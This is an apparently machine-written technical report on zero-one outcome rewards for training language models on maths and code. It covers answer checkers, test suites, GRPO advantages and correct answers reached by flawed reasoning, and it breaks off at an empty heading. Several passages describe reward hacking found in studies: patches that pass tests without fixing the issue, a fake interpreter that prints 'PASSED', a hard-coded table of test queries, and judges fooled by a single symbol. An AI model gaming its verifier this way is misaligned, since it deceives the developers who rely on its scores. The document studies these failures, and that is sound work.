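# Zero-one outcome rewards in mathematical reasoning and code generation

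## What a zero-one score records in mathematics and in code

A zero-one outcome reward is a score given to a language model in training. It is one if the final result of the model's response is correct and zero if it is not. Developers use it on tasks where software can check the result, mainly mathematical problems with a known answer and programming problems with a set of tests. They train the model by reinforcement learning, in which it makes many attempts, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Scoring costs little because nobody has to read the responses.

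A mathematical solution that contains a wrong step but still ends in the right number earns the same score as a flawless one. A mistake in a program is harder to miss, because a computer executes the program and most of its text can affect what happens. How far this contrast holds depends on what the scoring software checks.

### The response and the verdict

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is often a word, part of a word or a single symbol. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on the problem and what it has written so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in a given situation. Here the policy is the language model, the situation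 is the problem and the text so far, and the action is the next token.

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is called a chain of thought, a term from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), where it means the intermediate steps that lead to a final answer. The chain can be very long. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) report an average of more than 10,000 tokens for one family of models on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Writing out the steps also improves accuracy. When Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a six-billion-parameter model to state its answers without any steps, its success rate fell from 20.6 to 5.2 per cent.

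A rollout is one complete sampled response to a problem, including both the reasoning and the answer. The verifier judges the rollout and may be an answer checker, a test suite, a proof checker or a second language model.

The zero-one loss of a rollout is 0 if its final result is correct and 1 if it is not. The matching reward is one minus the loss, so the two carry the same information; training either minimises the first or maximises the second. Now suppose that a policy solves a given problem with probability ρ. Its expected reward on that problem is

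1 × ρ + 0 × (1 − ρ) = ρ.

The expected zero-one reward is the probability of a correct response. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) averages this probability over all problems to measure a model's performance. That average is the model's accuracy, and the average loss is its error rate. Much of the score's appeal is that training increases the same quantity that benchmarks measure. In practice, the average reward equals accuracy only if "correct" means "accepted by the verifier".

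*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with a zero-one reward, the success probability fully determines the distribution of rewards on a problem. The reward therefore cannot distinguish two policies that solve the problem equally often, even if one reasons soundly and the other has learned a shortcut that happens to work. Each score carries at most one bit of information, even for a response of ten thousand tokens.

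### One solution through the pipeline

In one problem from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems published by Cobbe and colleagues, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people. The model must work out how many each person eats. A sound response computes 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, then 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, then 96 ÷ 16 = 6, and puts the 6 inside a typesetting command that draws a box around it. Developers tell the model to use this command so that software can find the answer.

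The verifier first extracts that answer. The reward function of He and colleagues takes the answer that appears after the reasoning. Models do not always follow the requested format, so some pipelines have fallbacks. The pipeline in *HSRM* (2026), a paper on scoring candidate solutions, looks for a box, then for phrases such as "the answer is", and if both fail, takes the final number in the text. The verifier then normalises the answer, removing differences of formatting that do not matter, such as a stray space or a unit after the number, and compares the result with the stored reference answer. He and colleagues first test whether the two strings match. If they do not, a program called Math-Verify tests whether the two expressions are mathematically equivalent, so that 0.5 can match 1/2. The 6 matches, so the reward is one.

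In mathematics, the verifier in effect reads only the last line of a response. A second response to the same question might read: "Beth bakes 4 batches of 2 dozen. 4 + 2 = 6. Each person eats 6." The verifier extracts 6, compares it with the correct answer, also 6, and returns one without checking the addition. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) writes correctness as an equation between the model's full output and the correct answer, but notes that the equation concerns only the final answer.

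### One program through the pipeline

For code, the standard early example is HumanEval, a set of programming problems from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). One problem asks for a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the sum of the odd elements in even positions, counting from zero. The task description includes three examples: [5, 8, 7, 1] should return 12, [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] should return 9, and [30, 13, 24, 321] should return 0.

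Extraction here takes the program out of the response. The program then goes into a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or malicious code can do no damage. He and colleagues check the syntax before anything else, and a syntax error ends the matter with a zero. Their sandbox then runs the tests, and it also returns a failure if the program uses more than 50 gigabytes of memory. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, write the usual rule in two lines. If a problem has K tests and s_k is 1 when the program passes test k and 0 otherwise, then

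pass rate = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_K) / K,

reward = 1 if the pass rate equals 1, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model omits one condition and writes a function that adds up all the elements in even positions, whether or not they are odd. The function correctly returns 5 + 7 = 12 for the first list and 9 for the five threes. For the third list it returns 30 + 24 = 54, but the correct value is 0. The program passes two of the three tests, and its reward is zero, the same as for a program that does not run.

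In code, unlike in mathematics, the verifier's reference is a set of requirements for the program's behaviour, so the program's text need not resemble any model solution. Chen and colleagues argued for this because a problem usually has a great many correct programs, and their texts differ too much for comparison with a model solution to work. Someone has to supply these requirements, and their number is always finite. When DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, lacked the official tests for some contest problems, it had a language model write programs that generate test inputs. It used correct submissions to remove faulty tests, then selected tests that exposed flaws in incorrect submissions. Its contest tests also cover performance, so a correct but slow program can fail.

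The verifier receives the whole program, although comments and branches that no test reaches don't affect the score. It doesn't receive the chain of thought, so a model can spend pages on a mistaken explanation of why its algorithm works, then write a working algorithm and receive the full reward. Mathematics and code are therefore more alike than they first seem, because in both, given the result, the reasoning doesn't affect the verdict. They differ in the length of the result, which is a number in mathematics and perhaps forty lines of interlocking instructions in code.

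DeepSeek-AI deliberately chose a reward that it describes as depending only on the final prediction, without constraints on the reasoning. A model that judges answers in place of software may also score only the final answer. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the judge the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but withholds the reasoning so that it cannot bias the judgement.

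Mathematical proofs are hard to score by outcome because a proof has no final answer that can be checked in place of the whole argument. DeepSeek-AI left proofs out of its training problems because their correctness is difficult to determine, and He and colleagues excluded them as unverifiable. The exception is a proof in a formal language such as Lean, where a proof checker verifies every inference. For scoring, such a proof is more like a program than a worked solution in ordinary prose.

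### Where the recipe came from

Both verdicts were used to grade solutions or select among them before they were used as rewards. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 math problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by its final answer alone, and trained a second model on the labels to pick out good solutions. They called this second model a verifier, a narrower use of the word than in this report. OpenAI also released HumanEval that year, with 164 hand-written programming problems and an average of 7.7 tests per problem.

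*Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for using a zero-one score directly as the reward. The reward was 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. The training used problems from GSM8K and the harder MATH collection, along with instructions where a program can check compliance, but it did not include code. A few months later, DeepSeek-AI used RLVR on both mathematics and code to train one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model started as a general language model and had no further training except RLVR, during which its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

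Both systems modified the zero-one score. *Tulu 3* deducted 10 points when a response did not end properly, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero received an additional reward for marking off its reasoning from its answer, weighted equally with the accuracy reward. These changes concerned form, and the reward for substance remained all or nothing. DeepSeek-AI chose not to use a trained model to grade the reasoning more finely because it had found that policies learn to exploit such graders.

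### Counting success over several attempts

A model that fails on its first attempt may succeed on its fifth, so researchers report pass@k, the probability that the verifier accepts at least one of k sampled responses. If single attempts succeed independently with probability ρ, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − ρ)^k. The largest model that Chen and colleagues tested had a single-sample success rate of 0.17 on the problem about odd elements in even positions. Ten samples would include an accepted program about 84 per cent of the time.

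In practice nobody knows ρ, and researchers estimate pass@k from a limited number of samples. Chen and colleagues generate n samples, count the c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction has a simple meaning. C(n, k) counts all the sets of k samples that one could draw from the n, and C(n−c, k) counts the sets made up entirely of failures.

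If two of eight samples pass and k is 4, there are 70 ways to choose four samples and 15 ways to choose four of the six failures, so the estimate is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 6/8 = 0.25, which is plain accuracy. Putting the observed rate of 0.25 into the expression with ρ is simpler but gives a lower estimate for k = 4, 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 0.68. Chen and colleagues prove that this shortcut is biased, and the bias is systematically downward.

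### How a verdict becomes a training signal

A reinforcement learning algorithm uses the scores to adjust the model. The most common choice in RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward a partly written response will earn. GRPO replaces that network's prediction with an average: the policy writes a group of rollouts for the same problem, and the algorithm compares each rollout's reward with the group's mean. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, scored by a trained reward model; DeepSeek-AI later used groups of 16, scored by rules.

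Each rollout receives an advantage, which measures how much better it did than its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Say that the policy writes eight rollouts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation of zero-one rewards is the square root of mean × (1 − mean), here √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. A correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73 and an incorrect one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Two times 1.73 balances six times 0.58, as it must, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The division also makes the size of the reward irrelevant: with the 10 points of *Tulu 3* in place of one, the advantages would be the same. (Some software divides by n − 1 when it computes the standard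 deviation, which moves the figures to +1.62 and −0.54.)

Thrampoulidis and colleagues put the general case in closed form. If a share p of the group is correct, a correct rollout has the advantage √((1−p)/p) and an incorrect one −√(p/(1−p)). For a group of eight this gives:

| Correct rollouts | Mean reward | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
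| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

A rare success counts for a lot, and so does a rare failure. In the first and last rows every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group teaches the policy nothing. (The formula would divide zero by zero there; implementations add a tiny constant below the line to avoid it.)

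Groups in which every rollout receives the same score are common. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of N rollouts contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − p^N − (1−p)^N. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) uses this expression to argue that problems with even odds are the most informative. With N = 8, 99 per cent of groups are mixed at even odds, but fewer than 8 per cent are mixed for a problem that the policy solves once in a hundred attempts. He et al. measured the proportion of usable problems in real data before training their seven-billion-parameter model. Sampling 16 rollouts for each mathematical problem, they found that the model never solved 21.4 per cent of the problems and always solved 32.4 per cent, which left 46.2 per cent to learn from. For code, with eight rollouts for each problem, 48 per cent remained. For their larger model, with 32 billion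 parameters, about 37 per cent of the problems were usable in both mathematics and code.

Within a mixed group, each rollout has a single advantage. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the algorithm multiplies every term in that sum by the same advantage. *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026) describes this as all tokens receiving the same global credit. The zero-one score gives no basis for crediting tokens differently, because it doesn't indicate which ones earned it.

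If "4 + 2 = 6" is one of the two correct rollouts in the group of eight for the problem about Beth's cookies, each of its tokens receives +1.73, including the plus sign. Another rollout correctly computes 8 dozen and 96 cookies, then makes a mistake in the final division and answers 8. Each of its tokens receives −0.58, including those in the two correct steps. Such accidents may largely cancel over many problems and groups, provided that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, but whether they do is an empirical question.

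### Two failures under one name

The literature uses "false positive" for two different things, and figures for one do not apply to the other. In the first, the verifier accepts a wrong result. The program that lacked a check for odd numbers failed only on the third example, so the verifier would have accepted it if the test suite had contained just the first two. In the second, the verifier correctly accepts a right result that the model reached by flawed reasoning, as with 4 + 2 = 6.

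Cobbe and colleagues used "false positive" in the second sense in 2021, when they remarked that some of the solutions they had labelled correct would rest on flawed reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) also use it this way. Work on faulty verifiers mostly uses the first sense. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of such work, defines a false positive as a reward for a response that does not deserve one by the designer's own standard. Gupta and Joshi add that designers choose this standard, so a lucky answer counts as a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning but not if the designer only wants correct answers.

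In this report, a false positive means that a verifier accepted a wrong answer or a wrong program. A flawed correct solution is a response with a correct final answer and at least one wrong or unjustified step. More tests or a better parser will reduce false positives, but improving an answer checker can't catch flawed correct solutions such as 4 + 2 = 6, because the checker already judges the answer correctly.

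Verifiers also produce false negatives, rejecting correct answers or programs. One of the three sample problems that Cobbe and colleagues use to present GSM8K appears to have a wrong reference answer. Tina buys 36 sodas for a party of six, where three people drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. They drink 22 in total, which leaves 14. The reference solution adds an unexplained 3 to get 25, and gives the answer as 11. A model that reasons correctly and answers 14 would score zero.

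An outcome reward depends only on the final result, which may be an answer or a program's behaviour under tests. A process reward depends on the intermediate steps, which a trained model usually scores one by one. It could in principle penalise the response that added four batches to two dozen.

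## Correct work rejected and wrong work accepted

An answer checker gives a one only when it can establish that the model's answer equals the reference answer, so it returns zero if it has no rule for the way the number is written. A test suite gives a program a one unless some test fails, so a bug that no test touches does not lower the reward. Gaps in an answer checker therefore tend to produce false negatives, while gaps in a test suite tend to produce false positives. Measurements support this for mathematics. The results for code are more mixed, because developers also write tests that demand more than the task did, and these can reject correct programs.

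Both errors pull the average reward away from accuracy. Suppose that a policy answers a share ρ of problems correctly, and that the verifier accepts a share a of the wrong answers and rejects a share b of the correct ones. The average reward is then

ρ(1 − b) + (1 − ρ)a.

Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH collection. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct responses and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model acting as judge rejected 16.2 per cent of correct responses and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones. If a policy were right 60 per cent of the time, the checker would accept about 54 per cent of its responses and the judge about 64 per cent. The judge's figure is closer to 60 only because its two kinds of error partly cancel, and about a fifth of the responses it accepted would be wrong.

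### Answer checkers

A checker can parse an answer incorrectly before comparing it with the reference. He et al. examined five checkers before training their models and dropped two, one because it lost exponents, reading a boxed a² as a, and the other because it sometimes stalled. Losing the exponent only from the model's answer makes the checker reject a correct a², while losing it from the reference as well makes the checker accept the wrong answer a. Math-Verify, which they kept, can still fail on problems with several answers, where one response might end in "x = 2 or x = −3" and another in {−3, 2}.

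Comparing two answers requires a rule for every pair of forms that mean the same thing. Converting both answers to numbers matches 0.5 with 1/2, but not 3 hours with 180 minutes or an angle of 90° with one of 0.5π. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the last two pairs as examples and measures the effect of such gaps in the rules.

They took 1,000 problems from each of four training sets, collected two model responses to each, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label every response as right or wrong. On a sample of 1,000, its labels closely matched human ones. They then ran three widely used checkers on the responses of one strong reasoning model. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was above 99 per cent for all three. Recall, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, averaged only 86 per cent. It dropped to 78 per cent on the problems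 that He and colleagues had compiled, and below 60 per cent on a set of general science questions. Recall also fell as the models writing the answers got stronger, because the harder problems that only stronger models can solve tend to have answers the rules don't cover.

For *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems and kept the 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer and that a popular checker had marked wrong. Two language models re-examined these, and both judged the same 87,000 (38.5 per cent) correct. A manual check of 200 found one mistake. The abstract's phrase "over 38% of model-generated responses" is misleading, because the percentage is of rejected responses. The 87,000 are less than 9 per cent of the million or so responses sampled. The most common cause of these wrongful rejections was ordinary language in the answer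 or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

Some of these failures have little to do with mathematics. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, took 4,990 reference answers, rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning, and ran four checker configurations on the pairs. Every rejection is an error by construction, so nobody has to adjudicate. The acceptance rates were:

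| Configuration | Equivalent rewrites accepted |
|---|---|
| String normaliser descended from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% |
| Cascade of string, numeric and symbolic comparison | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% |

The two settings of Math-Verify gave different verdicts on half of the pairs. Under the default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93 per cent of the failures. For example, the checker could accept an expression but reject the same expression with a full stop after it. The string normaliser did well overall but rejected a quarter of the rewrites between fractions and decimals. The cascade never wrongly rejected an answer it could process, but it returned no verdict on the remaining 12.7 per cent, mostly because it could not parse them.

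Real models don't produce these variants in equal proportions, as Xin acknowledges, so recall in a training run would differ from 53.8 per cent. But papers rarely report which configuration they used, and a gap of about 41 points between configurations makes their accuracy figures hard to compare.

Answer checkers sometimes accept a wrong number. The cascade treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in ten thousand, so it accepts 10,001 when the reference answer is 10,000. In Xin's audit, it rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more. This tolerance is reasonable for rounded decimals, but a checker should catch off-by-one errors in counting problems.

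A wrong reference answer causes both errors, and better matching can't prevent them. In the GSM8K problem about the sodas, the correct answer, 14, earns nothing, while the wrong answer, 11, earns the full reward. He and colleagues tried to remove such problems by extracting the answer again from each written solution and discarding the problem if the two answers differed. Human reviewers still found entries such as "Which number is greater than 0.7", which had evidently lost its list of options. The model had still matched the stored answer at least once in 16 attempts. He and colleagues suspect that the model had trained on similar problems or that the answers were easy to guess.

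### A test suite is a sample

A test suite checks only a few of the inputs that a specification covers. For example, a model might be asked to write a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. In the Gregorian calendar, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that century years must be divisible by 400. If the model's function checks only for divisibility by 4, and the suite tests only 2023 (false), 2024 (true) and 2000 (true), the function passes all three tests and receives the full reward. It would fail a test for 1900, which it wrongly classifies as a leap year.

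A leap-year function that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 is wrong about three years in any 400. If a program fails on a share q of inputs, it passes K random tests with probability (1 − q)^K. With q = 3/400, a hundred random tests would still miss the bug 47 per cent of the time, while someone who knows the calendar can catch it with one test. Adding more tests helps only slowly unless the inputs are chosen from the places where programs tend to go wrong.

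Early code benchmarks had few tests. EvalPlus, a 2023 project, expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, and according to Gupta and Joshi this lowered pass@k by up to 19.3 to 28.9 per cent. The project also found errors in 11 per cent of HumanEval's reference solutions. It extended MBPP, another collection of short Python problems, from about three tests per task to about 105.

Larger test suites also make errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained small models on the original MBPP tests to study how test errors affect training. It audited 2,821 cases in which those tests had rewarded a program that the extended tests reject. Only 47.6 per cent of these programs were verifiably wrong. In two other model families, the shares were 45.4 and 62.8 per cent. Counting every program that fails the extra tests as a false positive can therefore overstate the number of false positives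 by a factor of about two.

### Patches to real software

Newer benchmarks use changes to existing software. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each based on a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The patch counts as correct if it passes tests the model cannot see, including those that accompanied the developers' own fix, known as the gold patch.

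In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) checked whether these tests accept wrong patches. Rajan gave a language model the issue, the tests and the opening lines of the gold patch, and asked it to write patches that pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the gold patch on further inputs, and counted a task only if the two behaved differently. With Claude Sonnet 4 writing the patches, the tests for 11 of 49 tasks (22.4 per cent) accepted a wrong patch. Gupta and Joshi cite 28.5 per cent from the first version of this audit, but three of the 14 tasks counted there turned out to pass only with the true fix. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate rose to 57.8 per cent. One of the accepted patches, for the web framework Django, sets the required security options only for the file names that appear in the test.

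A patch that behaves differently from the gold patch may be a legitimate alternative. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue mentions lowers the two rates to 8.2 and 21.8 per cent. An attacker also writes wrong patches on purpose, unlike an ordinary model. Rajan therefore also examined 873 patches that had passed their tests, taken from the training data of an open coding agent. Of these, 19.4 per cent behaved differently from the gold patch on a case that the issue describes, and a language model's review judged 6.9 per cent to be wrong fixes. In a newer set from Nvidia, the share was 2.3 per cent of 384. No person labelled these cases, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the gap between deliberate attacks and ordinary attempts is large. Many suites would accept a wrong patch if someone looked for one, while a few per cent of the patches they accepted from ordinary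 attempts were wrong.

The same benchmark also rejects correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious defects in 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent of the tasks, the tests enforced implementation details that a correct patch need not share. One test suite imports a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct patch that uses another name fails before any test runs. In a further 18.8 per cent, the tests covered behaviour that the task description didn't specify. One task describes a single bug in a function from the algebra library SymPy, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

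OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because a strong model kept failing them, so the 59.4 per cent rate of flawed tasks is weak evidence about the other 362. Even if all the others are sound, about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, are flawed. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that only 5 to 10 per cent of tasks are flawed, partly on the grounds that the project maintainers had merged the fixes. The merges are good evidence that the gold patches work, but they don't show that the tests would accept other working patches, which is what OpenAI's reviewers checked.

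OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. Its report *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. It explains that some tests are too strict because developers wrote them to validate one specific change, not to define every acceptable solution. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) then reviewed the whole set with 23 engineers, who spent 404 hours on it. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89.

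| Main defect | Usual effect | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grading software or environment decides the score | Rejects correct work | 247 |
| Tests require something the task never states | Rejects correct work | 141 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | Rejects correct work | 15 |
| Tests leave part of the change unchecked | Accepts incomplete work | 34 |
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | Makes the task easier | 22 |
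| Other | – | 21 |

Defects that tend to reject correct work outnumber all others by about five to one. Many in the first row involve scripts that could fail a correct patch, though not necessarily every time, for instance by running far more tests than necessary and exhausting the memory. Tests could also accept plainly wrong work. In one task they covered only the error paths of a new cache, so a function that always reports failure and another that does nothing would pass. The original set-up also ran the tests in the environment where the agent had just worked. Dan and colleagues showed that an agent could replace the Python interpreter with a script that prints "PASSED" and receive full marks without changing the source code.

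These counts don't show whether test suites more often reject correct work or accept wrong work, because the errors an audit finds depend on which results it examines. OpenAI's first audit began with tasks that a model had failed, and one of the two audits by Dan and colleagues examined failed runs. Audits of failures mostly find tests that are too strict. Tests that are too weak show up among the passes, which Rajan examined. After the 404 hours of repairs, an attack on 100 of the 642 remaining tasks still got wrong patches accepted on 23. One of those patches was a table of the 16 queries that the tests use.

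Tests for self-contained programs can also be too strict. If any shortest route between two points is a valid answer, several outputs may be right, and the sandbox of He and colleagues cannot handle such cases. Tests written by a language model can also reject correct work. A model wrote tests to block Rajan's wrong patches, and of the 105 that gave a clear result, 65 also rejected the gold patch. The mistakes included wrong import paths and a check that inverted the documented behaviour. Running every new test on a known correct solution catches these mistakes, if one exists.

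### Judging models

Developers use language models as judges where rules are inadequate, because a model can recognise that 180 minutes are 3 hours without a specific rule. Huang and colleagues tested several judging models on answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. A seven-billion-parameter reasoning model recovered 59 per cent of the correct answers among them, but about one in five of the answers it accepted was wrong. The best of the models trained specifically for verification recovered 86 per cent, and one in ten of the answers it accepted was wrong. When judging models checked only the answers that the rules had rejected, overall precision stayed above 98 per cent and recall rose by about three points.

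Judging models used alone tend to accept too many responses, including some that contain no answer. Gupta and Joshi tested responses that consisted only of a single symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6 per cent of these and GPT-4o 14.6 per cent. Huang and colleagues obtained similar results with empty characters and garbled text. Judges that write out their reasoning before the verdict were easy to fool, much more so than judges that return the verdict directly. A policy can discover such inputs during training, even though they are rare in ordinary responses.

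Not every model leans towards acceptance. Gupta and Joshi mention AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model that accepted only 2 per cent of wrong answers in one test but rejected 39.2 per cent of correct ones. On code, judging models can be unreliable even about a narrow question. Rajan had one predict whether a new test would reject a particular wrong patch while still accepting the gold patch. Of the 61 "yes" answers that could be checked by running the test, 31 were correct.

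## How a wrong step can lead to a correct answer

Even a perfect answer checker would accept "4 + 2 = 6" as a solution to the problem about Beth's cookies. A wrong step can come before a correct answer in several ways. The model may correct the error, which leaves a sound solution. The answer may not depend on the error, or a second error may cancel it. The conclusion may be true despite a gap in the argument. The model may also have recalled the answer instead of deriving it through the written steps, in which case there may be no solution at all.

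### Errors that do no damage

A model multiplying 17 by 6 might write "17 × 6 = 112. Wait, 60 + 42 is 102" and continue with 102. The first equation is false, but no later step uses it. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* told the language model that judged its solutions to treat such slips as part of the search for a method and not as errors.

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to search for solutions that take a wrong path, correct it and reach the right answer. Six standard models each produced fewer than 50 of these in 4,800 attempts. Four reasoning models, which are trained further and so write long chains of thought, each produced between 622 and 755. Most corrections followed a visible problem, such as a contradiction, but in the reasoning models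 22 to 35 per cent followed only an expression of doubt. Only about a quarter of these doubts concerned a path that was wrong.

Prompting a model to question its work can help it recover from a wrong step. Kim and colleagues cut off failed solutions partway, inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. About 15 per cent of the failed attempts then reached the right answer. Some also recovered without the phrase, but almost none did when the model continued from 90 per cent of the failed solution.

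Models can learn to correct wrong steps from examples. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small models on school-level problems whose solutions contained deliberate errors, each followed immediately by its correction. These models solved more problems than models trained only on error-free solutions, and they rarely made errors themselves.

Other errors stay in the solution without affecting the answer. Suppose a problem asks for |x|, the absolute value of x, and the model finds x = −5 when the true value is 5. It answers 5 and receives the full reward. Rounding, taking a maximum and multiplying by zero can hide an error in the same way.

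Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, measured how often models reach correct answers through invalid solutions. They used iGSM, a program that generates school-style word problems and records which quantities each step needs, so software can check every step of a solution. They trained small models from scratch only on valid solutions with at most 15 operations. On new problems with 15 operations, 0.5 per cent of the correct answers came with an invalid solution. On problems with 23 operations, the share was 31.6 per cent, or 750 solutions.

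About half of the 750 broke the rules of the notation, for instance by using a symbol that the model had never defined. In 377 others, some step used the wrong quantity:

| Why the answer was still correct | Solutions |
|---|---|
| The wrong quantity led to the same value as the right one | 234 |
| A later step multiplied the wrong value by zero | 119 |
| The wrong value fed into the answer, which still came out right | 20 |
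| No later step used the wrong value | 4 |

In one case the model multiplied the number of a cheetah's mitral valves by the number of cells in the wrong organ. The cheetah in the problem had no mitral valves, so the product was zero and would also have been zero with the right organ.

These proportions would not carry over to ordinary mathematics, because all arithmetic in iGSM is modulo 23, which leaves only 23 possible values, and about 15 per cent of the problems have the answer 0. But models also produce correct answers with invalid steps in tasks without modular arithmetic. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to write out the steps of a standard search algorithm before giving a route through a maze. Among correct routes, the share with a valid search record fell from 93 per cent on easy mazes to 52 per cent on the hardest. *Interpretable Traces,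 Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) tested small models on question answering and found correct answers with incorrect steps in 25.7 to 71.5 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset.

### Errors that cancel

The whole numbers from 1 to 10 add up to 10 × 11 / 2 = 55. Suppose a model instead writes 10 × 12 / 2 and evaluates it as 55. The expression equals 60, so the model has made a second mistake that cancels the first. A random slip would rarely produce 55, but the total is well known, and a model that has seen it many times may write it down regardless of the formula.

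Errors are more likely to cancel by chance when each step has few possible results. Suppose each of n steps passes along one of two values, such as a plus or minus sign, and flips it by mistake with probability e, independently of the other steps. Two flips restore the original value, so the final value is correct whenever the number of flips is even.

The binomial theorem gives the probability of an even number of flips. Expanding ((1 − e) + e)^n yields one term for each possible number of flips, and the terms add up to 1. Expanding ((1 − e) − e)^n yields the same terms, but with a minus sign wherever the number of flips is odd. Adding the two expansions removes the odd terms and doubles the even ones, so

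P(correct end) = (1 + (1 − 2e)^n) / 2,

P(no errors) = (1 − e)^n.

With 20 steps and an error rate of 5 per cent per step, the final sign is correct with probability 0.56, but every step is correct with probability only 0.36. The share of chains with a correct final sign that contain at least one error is therefore 1 − 0.36/0.56, or about 36 per cent. Nearly all of these contain exactly two errors. With 100 steps, the share rises to 99 per cent, because the final sign is still correct about half the time, while chains without errors are very rare.

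The effect shrinks quickly when the steps have more possible results. If there are m possible values and an error replaces the current one with any of the others at random, the probability of a correct end is

1/m + (1 − 1/m)(1 − em/(m − 1))^n.

For 20 steps and an error rate of 5 per cent, this gives:

| Possible values | Correct endings | Share of correct endings that contain an error |
|---|---|---|
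| 2 | 56.1% | 36.1% |
| 23 | 37.0% | 3.2% |
| 1,000 | 35.9% | 0.07% |

Random cancellation therefore matters for signs, parities and yes-or-no questions, and hardly matters for chains of three-digit numbers. But real errors are not random. For iGSM, which has 23 possible values, the toy model predicts that about 3 per cent of correct answers contain an error. In the hardest problems of Puduppully and colleagues, about 16 per cent of correct answers came from solutions with a step that used the wrong quantity, mostly because of repeated values and zeros.

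The structure of a problem can cancel an error. In one example, a quantity A should be 6, but the model gets 15. The problem then defines B as A + 5 and asks for 9 times the difference between B and A. That difference is 5 whatever the value of A, so the error doesn't affect the final answer, 45.

### Gaps that the problem forgives

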